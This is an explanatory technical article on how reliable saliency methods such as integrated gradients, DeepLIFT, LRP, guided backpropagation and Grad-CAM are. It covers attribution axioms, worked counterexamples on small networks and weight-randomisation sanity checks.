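# How reliable are integrated gradients and other saliency methods?

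## How saliency methods assign importance to inputs

A saliency method gives each feature of an input, such as a pixel, colour value or word, a score for how much it contributed to a trained neural network's output. Researchers call the list of scores an attribution, and a saliency map shows it as a picture. If a network labels a photograph "fireboat", the map is a heatmap of the photograph, bright where pixels have high scores and dark where they have low ones.

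Developers use saliency maps to look for faults in their models, and researchers have tested them with doctors who read retinal scans. There are now dozens of methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, drew on 105 works, 56 of which introduced a method, and concluded that no method is free of assumptions. Two methods often rank the features of the same input differently, and a map that looks sensible can still misrepresent what the network computed. Faithfulness is the usual term for the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model computes, as opposed to what looks plausible to a person.

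### Three questions, one map

People bring at least three questions to a saliency map, and they don't always notice which one they are asking.

One way to show which features produced an output is to divide the output score among them. For example, if a network gives "fireboat" a score of 0.99, that score is divided among the image's pixels. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the prediction, relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input, often all zeros or a black image, that represents the absence of any signal.

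The direct way to find out how a feature affects a network's output is to change the feature and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Most saliency methods use gradients instead, which predict the effect of a tiny change but may not usefully predict the effect of a large one. Sarpong and Commey list mistaking attribution for the effect of an intervention as a major source of misreading in high-stakes fields.

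An attribution map can suggest that a model uses a cue it should ignore. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, and found that the word "charles" worked as a trigger for "yes or no". In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) found high scores on a notch in a retinal photograph, although the notch has nothing to do with eye disease. They guessed, but did not confirm, that some makes of camera had recorded more of certain kinds of case, so that the notch helped to predict the diagnosis. One map can't confirm such a suspicion, because it covers a single input and the suspicion is about the model's behavior over many inputs.

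### The network as a function

Every method below treats the network as a function f that takes n numbers and returns a single number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A classifier has one output per class, so the user first picks a class, usually the one with the highest score. The raw score for a class is its logit, and the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

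It matters whether a method attributes a class's logit or its probability, because the probability can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the logits for that reason. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues preferred the probability because it depends on the other classes, and they wanted the attribution to cover why the network chose this label over the others.

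Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. The ReLU makes f piecewise linear. If the layers had no nonlinear function, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs, and its coefficients would fully explain the output.

The gradient of f is the list of slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ, each measuring how fast the output changes as feature i increases and the other features stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes all the slopes in one pass from the output back to the input. A ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative, so an inactive ReLU blocks any gradient that reaches it.

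### Four formulas

The simplest saliency method uses the gradient as it is:

Gradientᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Simonyan and colleagues justified the gradient method with a linear approximation. Close to a given image, the score f behaves like a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient supplying the weights. The pixels with the largest gradients are those that need to change least to affect the score most. These maps carried information about where objects are. Boxes drawn with their help gave an error of 46.4% in a 2013 localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, although the network had never been trained on object positions.

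Multiplying each slope by the feature's own value gives gradient × input:

(Gradient × input)ᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the gradient multiplied by the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. In a linear model, this is the input's coefficient times its value.

Raw gradient maps of photographs look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the slopes themselves jump about. They took one image, added noise too faint for a person to see, and followed the slopes at a single pixel as the noise grew. The network classified the image correctly the whole way, yet the slopes changed a great deal. Their remedy was to average over n noisy copies:

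SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Each εₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Judged by eye, a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best pictures, and using more than 50 copies changed little. The same averaging works on top of other saliency methods. Some definitions average the absolute values of the gradients instead. Sarpong and Commey, who use this version, point out that it is not the gradient of any smoothed model, whereas the signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of f.

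None of these formulas works well where the function is flat. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) gives the example of a photograph that a network labelled "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961, although the gradient × input values add up to only 0.000046. When the photograph is dimmed step by step towards black, the results show that the score rises steeply with brightness while the picture is still very dark, then levels off at about a fifth of full brightness. At full brightness the gradients are close to zero, so the gradient × input values reflect almost none of that rise.

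Integrated gradients (IG), the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, collects the slopes along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the integral is the average slope for feature i along that line. In practice, a program estimates the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the estimate within 5% of the integral. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, a property called completeness, and using more points if they don't.

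If a feature has the same value in the input as in the baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in front of the integral is zero, so IG gives that feature zero attribution regardless of how the network uses it. Smilkov and colleagues describe a similar effect in maps multiplied by the image. If black is coded as 0, the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

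### A linear example

The function f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂ outputs 2 − 3 = −1 at the input (1, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

The gradient is (2, −1), and since the slopes are the same everywhere, SmoothGrad also gives (2, −1). Gradient × input gives (2 × 1, −1 × 3) = (2, −3). For IG, the average slope along the line is (2, −1) and the difference between input and baseline is (1, 3), so the product is (2, −3). The gradient × input and IG attributions each add up to the output, −1, but the gradient's entries add up to 1, which has no such interpretation.

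Even on this simple model, the gradient ranks x₁ as the more important feature by size, while IG ranks x₂ first. Both rankings are correct because the methods measure different things. The gradient measures how much the output would change if a feature changed, and adding one unit to x₁ moves the output by 2, compared with 1 for x₂. IG measures how much each feature contributed to this output, and x₂, whose value is 3, subtracted more from the total than x₁ added.

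At the input (1, 0), IG gives x₂ a score of zero because x₂ equals its baseline value. The gradient for x₂ is still −1, so the zero does not mean that the model ignores x₂.

### Other ways of passing the score back

Several well-known methods, collectively called modified backpropagation, change the backward pass itself. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which computes the ordinary gradient but also discards every negative signal that reaches a ReLU on the way back. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output score and distributes it backwards from each neuron to that neuron's inputs, keeping the total the same in every layer. *Learning Important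 Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which replaces slopes with finite differences between each neuron's activation on the input and on a reference input.

Two other common methods are Grad-CAM and SHAP. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each grid of activations in the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds the grids together and drops the negative values. It then stretches the resulting coarse map (14 by 14 cells for some common networks) over the image. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses the Shapley value from game theory. It scores each feature by how much the output changes when that feature is added, averaged over all the orders in which features can be added.

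### From scores to pictures

An attribution for a colour image has three signed numbers per pixel, but a heatmap usually shows only one brightness value per pixel, so it leaves out some of the information.

Suppose a pixel scores +4 on red, −4 on green and 0 on blue. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value over the three channels, which is 4. Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 DeepLIFT paper summed the channels, which gives 0 and leaves the pixel dark. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog summed the absolute values, which gives 8. Taking the maximum discards two of the channels, summing lets opposite contributions cancel, and using absolute values removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class. In the linear example, absolute values turn (2, −3) into (2, 3), so the feature that lowered the output appears brightest on the map.

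The sign of a raw gradient can depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. Smilkov and colleagues note that a dark ball on a bright background gets negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background gets positive ones, though "ball" is the right answer both times. They found absolute values clearer for photographs, but the sign was informative and worth keeping for handwritten digits, which were always white on black.

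A few pixels usually have far higher scores than the rest, so a map with brightness scaled to the maximum score shows little else. In the 2019 study of visualisations, the unclipped IG map of the fireboat showed roughly the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held 7.7% of the total attribution. To show 80% of the total, a map of about a million pixels would have to show about 150,000 of them.

The usual way to make more of a saliency map visible is clipping, which sets every score above some percentile to the value at that percentile. This removes the differences among the top pixels. Many displays also clip low scores. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) describes a rendering that flattens everything under the 80th percentile and caps everything over the 99th. Four fifths of the scores therefore appear as one uniform shade, which partly explains why such maps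 look crisp.

These choices change what experts see. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues showed five ophthalmologists pairs of maps for 87 retinal images. Both maps in a pair used the same IG scores, but one was unclipped, while the other set scores below the 30th percentile to zero and capped those above the 95th. The doctors preferred the unclipped maps about two to one. Those maps missed important features more often, but the clipped maps more often highlighted irrelevant ones. The study did not measure whether either version made the doctors' diagnoses more accurate.

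Last, most software rescales each map to a fixed range, which discards the absolute size of the scores. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this scaling hides that IG scores sum to a definite total, but they doubt that it affects how people perceive the maps. Even so, a map whose scores sum to 0.000046 can look as vivid as one whose scores sum to 0.99. Some displays then multiply the map by the photograph, so the photograph's edges appear even if the scores contain none.

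### No correct map to compare with

Anyone can check an attribution for f = 2x₁ − x₂ against the formula. There is no similar check for a large image classifier, because an attribution should match the computation that produced the score, and nobody has an independent record of that computation in terms of pixels. A person can point to the boat in the photograph, but that doesn't show how the classifier used those pixels.

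In the fireboat image, gradient × input highlighted pixels below a bridge that seem irrelevant to the label. The picture alone can't show whether the network relied on those pixels or the method misreported what it relied on. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog argues that a fault in the model is unlikely because the prediction was correct. That argument is weak, since a network can reach the correct label using the wrong pixels, as the notch in the retinal photograph suggests. The sum of 0.000046 is much stronger evidence against the method.

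Many early evaluations relied on visual inspection. Smilkov and colleagues, who say that there is no ground truth, looked through 200 images and checked whether the highlights stayed on the object and whether the maps for two different objects in one picture differed. The first check favors maps that agree with human judgment, so if a network relies on the background, a map that accurately shows this will fail.

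In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues considered ways to test attribution methods empirically. One is to scramble the pixels with the highest attribution and measure how far the network's score drops, but the score may drop only because the scrambled image resembles nothing in the training data. Another is to measure how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn by a person around the object. Their integrated gradients map for a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf, which may well have helped the network, but this test would count the leaf as an error. In every empirical test they could think of, they could not separate the effects of the altered data, the model and the attribution method. So they started from axioms, properties that any attribution method should have on any network, because they could prove that a method has them without a correct map to compare against.

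## Two axioms and the methods that break them

A network small enough to work out by hand can refute a general claim about a saliency method, and Sundararajan and colleagues built their case on such networks. They put two axioms first, Sensitivity and implementation invariance, and showed that the gradient, guided backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT each break at least one of them. Three more axioms helped them choose among the methods that were left. With x for the input and x′ for the baseline, the five are:

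- Sensitivity: if x and x′ differ in exactly one feature and f(x) differs from f(x′), that feature must get a non-zero attribution.
- The dummy axiom: if the output never depends on a feature, whatever values the other features take, that feature must get zero.
- Implementation invariance: if two networks give the same output for every input, they must get the same attributions, however different they are inside.
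- Completeness: the attributions must add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Linearity: if a network outputs a × f₁ + b × f₂, its attributions must be a times those for f₁ plus b times those for f₂.

Some of these axioms come from the economics of cost sharing, which studies how to divide the cost of a joint project among the people who use it. Completeness is stricter than Sensitivity for any method that gives zero attribution to features still at their baseline values, such as IG and DeepLIFT. If only one feature has changed, Completeness requires its attribution to equal the whole change in the output, while Sensitivity requires only that it be nonzero.

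Implementation invariance compares two networks on the same inputs. It is easy to confuse with input invariance, a requirement from *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) that concerns re-encoded inputs.

### Where the output stops rising

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. Since x is the only feature, Sensitivity requires it to have a non-zero score. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so both the gradient and gradient × input give 0. IG averages the slope over the line from 0 to 2, which is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. It multiplies that average, 1/2, by the distance of 2 to give x a score of 1, the full change in the output.

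SmoothGrad gives a nonzero result only if at least one noisy copy of the input lands below 1, where the slope isn't zero. With noise of standard deviation 0.4, which is 20% of the distance from baseline to input, about one copy in 160 does. An average over 50 copies is therefore exactly zero in roughly three runs out of four.

Other photographs behave like the fireboat, whose score levels off long before full brightness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, varied the brightness of thirty random photographs in the same way, and the probability of the winning class levelled off for all thirty. The logits and the activations in the intermediate layers levelled off too, so the softmax, which squashes large scores towards 1, is not the only cause.

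They also checked whether the gradient was highlighting real evidence that a person would overlook. For a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera", most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those regions raised the score slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966. The network could therefore produce its answer without those pixels, and the gradient map was a poor guide to what had produced the score.

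In an example from the same paper, a language model predicted the next word after "the shareholders claimed more" and gave "than" a probability of 0.53. The gradient's score for "more" was −0.0009, while IG gave it 0.66 and gave the other words smaller positive and negative scores. To an English reader, "more" is plainly the word that calls for "than", but the network could in principle have relied on something else.

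### One function, two networks

DeepLIFT was designed to step over flat regions by using differences instead of slopes. Its trouble is with the other axiom. The standard counterexample, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is a pair of small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The functions f and g differ only in which neuron subtracts the 1. In f the outer neuron subtracts it, and in g an inner neuron subtracts it from x₁ beforehand.

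The two networks compute the same function. If x₁ is at least 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1, so f and g agree. If x₁ is below 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 is negative and f outputs 0. In g, ReLU(x₁ − 1) is 0, so the input to its outer ReLU is zero or less and g also outputs 0.

At the input (3, 1) both networks output 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) both output 0.

For IG, the line from baseline to input consists of the points (3α, α). The output along this line is zero until α = 1/2 and equals 2α − 1 afterwards. The gradient is (0, 0) on the first half and (1, −1) on the second, so the average is (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying by the distances 3 and 1 gives (1.5, −0.5). The calculation is the same for f and g.

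For each ReLU in the network, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the change in the neuron's output by the change in its input, and uses the quotient where backpropagation would use the slope.

In f, the input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 at the baseline to 1, and its output goes from 0 to 1, so the change in output divided by the change in input is 1/2. For each inner ReLU, this quotient is 1. The score for x₁ is 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5, and the score for x₂ is 1 × 1 × (−1) × 1/2 = −0.5.

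In g, the outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so its quotient is 1. The inner neuron ReLU(x₁ − 1) has an input that goes from −1 to 2 and an output that goes from 0 to 2, so its quotient is 2/3. This gives x₁ an attribution of 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 and x₂ an attribution of −1. The attributions add up to 1 in each network, so completeness holds in both, but they are split differently between x₁ and x₂ even though the networks compute the same function.

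Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives the two networks different attributions. Whether it does depends on how LRP handles a neuron's bias, the constant the neuron adds to its weighted sum (here −1). In f, the outer neuron receives 3 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and −1 from the bias. If LRP shares the output only between the two features, in proportion to 3 and −1, they get 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the same procedure gives 2 and −1.

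The other option, called ε-LRP, is to assign a share to the bias. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that ε-LRP equals gradient × input in a network whose only nonlinear function is the ReLU. The gradient at (3, 1) is (1, −1), so the attribution is (3, −1) for both f and g.

| Method | f at (3, 1) | g at (3, 1) | Sum |
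|---|---|---|---|
| IG | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| LRP, no share for the bias | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| LRP, bias takes a share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | 2 |

The method in the last row passes the implementation invariance test, but its scores add up to 2 when the output changed by 1, because the missing −1 was assigned to the bias. This version of LRP is equivalent to gradient × input, so it also gives x a score of zero in 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

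### Why differences don't chain

Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along each path from the output back to the input, then adds the products. By the chain rule, the result is the slope of the whole function, whatever the intermediate steps were. Gradients therefore satisfy implementation invariance, and so does IG, which averages them. DeepLIFT multiplies its quotients in the same way, but the chain rule doesn't apply to them, so its result can depend on the intermediate steps.

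Sundararajan and colleagues express the failure as an inequality between quotients of differences, but with the single chain of quantities they print, the middle terms cancel and the two sides are equal. The failure needs at least two features that change together, as in g. Along the line from baseline to input, x₂ lowers the outer ReLU's input from the start, while ReLU(x₁ − 1) stays at zero for the first third. The outer ReLU's input therefore falls from 0 to −1/3 before rising to 1. DeepLIFT uses only the endpoints, 0 and 1, so it treats this ReLU as active throughout, although it is inactive for half the line. In f, the endpoints are −1 and 1, and the resulting quotient of 1/2 happens to equal the fraction of the line on which the ReLU is active.

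DeepLIFT is still useful. In experiments on digits, photographs and film reviews, Ancona and colleagues found that its results correlated very highly with those of IG, and they recommend it as a faster approximation. They make an exception for networks that multiply signals together. Take h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂), again at (3, 1) with a baseline of zero. The output is 2. DeepLIFT in the form they analysed gives (2, 2), which adds up to 4, so it violates completeness too. IG gives (4/3, 2/3), which adds up to 2. They saw DeepLIFT fail on recurrent networks, whose gates multiply signals in this way, and Sarpong and Commey caution that its relationship to IG doesn't carry over to attention layers either.

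### Discarding the negative signals

Guided backpropagation and the older DeconvNet also fail on the network f. Zeiler and Fergus used DeconvNet to project a neuron's activity back onto the image. Both methods discard negative signals on the backward pass, but only DeconvNet lets a positive signal through where the ReLU was inactive on the forward pass.

In f, the neuron ReLU(x₂) feeds the outer neuron with a weight of −1. The signal that comes back to it is therefore never positive, so both methods give x₂ a score of zero for every input. With (3, 0) as the baseline and (3, 1) as the input, only x₂ differs and the output falls from 2 to 1, so a score of zero for x₂ violates Sensitivity. The ordinary gradient handles this case correctly, giving x₂ a slope of −1.

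Guided backpropagation violates two more axioms on an even smaller network. In this network, two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the output is the first minus the second, which is always 0. For a positive x, guided backpropagation keeps the signal of +1 from the first neuron and discards the −1 from the second, so it gives x a score of 1. This violates the dummy axiom, because the output doesn't depend on x. It also violates implementation invariance, because x would get a score of 0 in a network that just outputs 0, even though the two networks compute the same function. These faults don't explain why guided backpropagation's maps resemble the input image.

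### The same probabilities from different logits

A method can satisfy implementation invariance and still give different maps for two classifiers that behave identically. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that the softmax ignores anything that all the logits have in common. If a network's logits are f₁, …, f_C and someone adds the same function q(x) to each, the probability of class i becomes

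exp(fᵢ + q) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + q) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

because the factor exp(q) cancels. Every probability stays the same for every input. The gradient of logit i, however, goes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇q, and q can be anything.

For example, suppose a two-class network has the logits 2x₁ − x₂ and 0. Adding 10x₂ to both doesn't change the difference between them, so the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of the first logit changes from (2, −1) to (2, 9). At the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, that logit's IG attribution also changes, from (2, −3) to (2, 27), so x₂, which had counted against the class, now seems to provide almost all the evidence for it.

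No axiom forbids this, since the two first logits are different functions of the input. But the difference doesn't matter to a user who sees or acts on only the probability. It doesn't affect the usual training loss either, because that loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applied the trick to VGG19, an image classifier. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image regardless of the class, while those computed from its probabilities did not change.

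Networks that nobody has tampered with don't usually produce maps like that. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that this is because the logits also carry an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and logit gradients are orderly when this model is good. To test this, they trained an image classifier with an extra term that improved the implicit model but lowered the classifier's accuracy by about six points. They then ranked pixels by gradient, replaced the lowest-ranked ones with the image's mean value, and measured how well a standard classifier performed on the altered images. The specially trained network's gradients were better at identifying pixels the standard classifier didn't need than the standard classifier's own gradients were.

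This result is hard to reconcile with reading a logit gradient as a record of one network's decision, because another network's gradients should not explain a classifier better than its own. The paper advises practitioners to avoid logit gradients if they can.

One way to avoid this problem is to attribute the probability, or the difference between two logits, because q cancels in both. Srinivas and Fleuret show that q doesn't affect the gradient of the loss either, but they then manipulate that gradient by adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss. A ripple of 0.001 × sin(10,000 x₁), for example, changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope in x₁ by 10. It affects IG much less, changing the score for x₁ by at most 0.002, because the ups and downs in the slope average out along the line. Gradients of the loss are also close to zero when the network is confident, so small irregularities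 can overwhelm them.

Experiments also don't settle whether to use logits or probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities and IG-type methods did better with logits, while neither was consistently better for plain gradient methods.

### Is a zero gradient wrong?

All this assumes that the axioms are worth having, and there is an obvious objection to Sensitivity. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat at x = 2, so a gradient of zero correctly describes how a slight change in x would affect the output.

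As in the linear example, 2x₁ − x₂, ranking features by slope can give a different order from ranking them by contribution. Ancona and colleagues call the slopes local attributions and the contributions global attributions, and they think people who ask for an explanation usually want the contributions. Local attributions are suited to other tasks, such as finding the smallest change to an image that makes a network misclassify it.

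Sensitivity is defined relative to a baseline, and the gradient doesn't use one. The axiom therefore rules out the gradient as a measure of how much a feature contributed relative to a baseline, but has no bearing on it as a measure of the effect of small changes. The reflex camera example doesn't count against this second use either, because blacking out a whole region is a large change. But people look at gradient maps to find out what the network relied on, and the objection holds for that purpose.

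A more serious complaint is that Sensitivity is a weak requirement. It covers only inputs that differ from the baseline in one feature, and a photograph differs from a black baseline in many thousands, so the axiom doesn't directly constrain the photograph's map. A rule that divides f(x) − f(x′) equally among all the features that differ from the baseline satisfies Sensitivity, implementation invariance, completeness and linearity. For the fireboat photograph, this rule would give every nonzero colour value the same score, which is useless as an explanation. Of the five axioms, only the dummy axiom excludes it.

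Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that methods other than IG also satisfy their two main axioms. Their argument that IG is unique relies on their other three axioms and a symmetry condition on the path.

### Should a network's internals count?

A network often has more parameters than it needs, so two training runs can in principle arrive at different weights for the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for implementation invariance because they think it undesirable for attributions to depend on which weights the training reached. Engineers also routinely merge adjacent layers of a finished network to make it run faster. Merging leaves the outputs unchanged, apart from rounding, but it changes the neurons, so a rule that works neuron by neuron can give different attributions.

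However, f and g do compute their output through different steps, and an explanation of what a model computes could reasonably describe either the function or the steps. Someone who wants to know the steps may welcome a method that distinguishes f from g. Ancona and colleagues allow for this view. They don't claim that gradient-based methods are generally superior, and they note that some backpropagation methods outside that family have other desirable properties. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, computes its map from a layer inside the network. Two networks that compute the same function need not have similar layers, so a strict ban on using a network's internals would exclude Grad-CAM.

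But a method that gives up implementation invariance must also break either linearity or the dummy axiom. Suppose a single network outputs f − g. Its output is always zero, so neither feature has any effect and the dummy axiom requires (0, 0). DeepLIFT gives it the attributions for f minus those for g, which is (1.5, −0.5) − (2, −1) = (−0.5, 0.5). The same construction shows that any method that satisfies linearity but gives two equivalent networks different attributions must give non-zero scores to features that do nothing, which few people would want to defend.

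The extra information is also hard to use, since nobody could work out from the scores (2, −1) that g subtracts its 1 early. To understand the steps, it makes more sense to study the neurons directly than to try to infer the steps from a map of the input. For the narrower task of dividing an output among the input features, the case for implementation invariance seems stronger.

### Choosing a method by its axioms

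Sarpong and Commey use axioms in a more relaxed way. In their view, asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, and that is a modelling decision for the user to make and report. Their 2026 survey checks more than twenty methods against nine axioms. These are its verdicts for the methods and axioms discussed here, with "depends" where the answer varies with the network or the rule:

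| Method | Sensitivity | Dummy | Implementation invariance | Completeness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Gradient × input | depends | yes | yes | depends | yes |
| SmoothGrad | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| IG | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | depends | yes | yes |
| LRP | depends | depends | depends | yes | yes |
| Guided backpropagation | no | no | no | no | no |
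| DeconvNet | no | no | no | no | no |
| Grad-CAM | depends | depends | depends | no | yes |

Some of these entries overstate which axioms the methods satisfy. The network f − g shows that DeepLIFT can break the dummy axiom, unless "does not depend" means that no connection leads from the feature to the output. LRP satisfies completeness only if the biases receive no share of the relevance. Grad-CAM drops negative values, so its map for −f is not the negative of its map for f, as linearity would require. A second table in the survey lists DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as implementation-invariant without qualification, which the 2017 counterexample contradicts. Sarpong and Commey do warn that borderline entries rest on judgment and that software versions of a method may differ from its formula. Even so, a user who picks a method for a particular axiom would benefit from testing it on a two-input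 network first.

IG is the only method in this table with a "yes" in every column. This is less surprising than it looks, because its inventors chose the axioms and designed the method together. Sarpong and Commey list as open questions which axioms people would endorse for an explanation and whether methods that satisfy those axioms are more useful. They also separate the axioms from experimental results, such as whether a map changes when someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers, because those results can vary with the architecture, dataset and software.

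## Tests that randomise the model's weights or labels

Overwriting a trained network's weights with random numbers erases what the network learned. If its saliency map looks the same afterwards, the map can't have been showing that. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this reasoning in 2018. Neither needs a correct map for comparison, and researchers who propose new saliency methods still often run them.

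### The weight test and the label test

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of the output layer and recomputed the map, then did the same to each layer below it in turn until no trained weights were left. For Inception v3, a photograph classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps, each covering a block of layers. They also tested small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). In a variant, they randomised a single layer and kept the trained weights everywhere else.

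In the label test, the researchers shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2, and trained networks until they got over 95% of the training examples right. Because the shuffled labels have no connection to the pictures, a network can only memorise them, and it does no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method produces the same maps for both, they can't reveal the relationship between images and labels that the normal network learned.

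"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used several measures of similarity. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The paper computed it on both the signed scores and their absolute values. For photographs, it added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the edge directions in each picture. As a check, the paper compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average of every measure was within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive value means that two maps share some structure.

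### Which maps changed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by guided backpropagation's. Their maps barely changed as the researchers randomised the upper layers. For one X-ray from a contest on estimating children's bone age, the researchers described the guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and a completely random one as virtually indistinguishable.

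In an earlier version of their paper, Adebayo and colleagues described guided backpropagation as completely invariant to the weights. They later wrote in an erratum on their code page that it is invariant only to the weights of the higher layers, and that randomising the lower layers distorts the map. They consider their overall findings unchanged because the map from a fully random network still looks very similar to the input image.

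The correction narrows the failure, but the failure is still serious. The upper layers combine features into classes, so a map that ignores those layers can't explain why the network chose one class over another. Later proofs show that the backward rule itself causes this insensitivity.

### A random network can draw edges

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no trained model, yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps. The researchers warn of confirmation bias, because a person who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its outline.

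They showed how this can happen in a network with one layer, which slides a 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for the pixel in row i and column j is

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ a(i + k, j + m) × w(k, m)

where k and m run from −1 to 1, w holds the nine filter weights, and a is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't. In an evenly lit region, all nine ReLUs are in the same state, so the gradient is either the sum of the nine weights or zero. Near an edge, some may be active and others not, which gives a different value. The map can therefore trace edges even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they don't prove it.

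### Why integrated gradients both passes and fails

When the model's weights were randomised, the integrated gradients maps still showed the input's shapes, but the rank correlation between their signed scores and those from the trained model fell to zero.

A linear model f(x) = w · x shows why. The gradient is w, so with random weights the gradient map is white noise. With baseline x′, the IG attribution for feature i is wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). (The paper prints half this value because of a stray factor in the integral, but then the attributions would add up to only half the change in the output.) With a black baseline and random weights, the IG map is the image with each pixel multiplied by a random number.

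For example, take three pixels with values 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The random weights (−1.2, 0.7, 0.4) give the scores (−1.08, 0.07, 0), and the weights (0.8, −1.1, 2) give (0.72, −0.11, 0). Both sets of scores rank the pixels from brightest to darkest by absolute value. But the signs have flipped, so the signed rankings are opposite. Over thousands of pixels, some scores flip from positive to negative and others from negative to positive, and the signed correlation averages about zero.

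Adebayo and colleagues tested how much the input matters in this product by multiplying a fixed image by different random vectors. The image dominated the result. Gradient × input also has the input as a factor, as in effect do DeepLIFT and some versions of LRP, so the problem isn't unique to IG.

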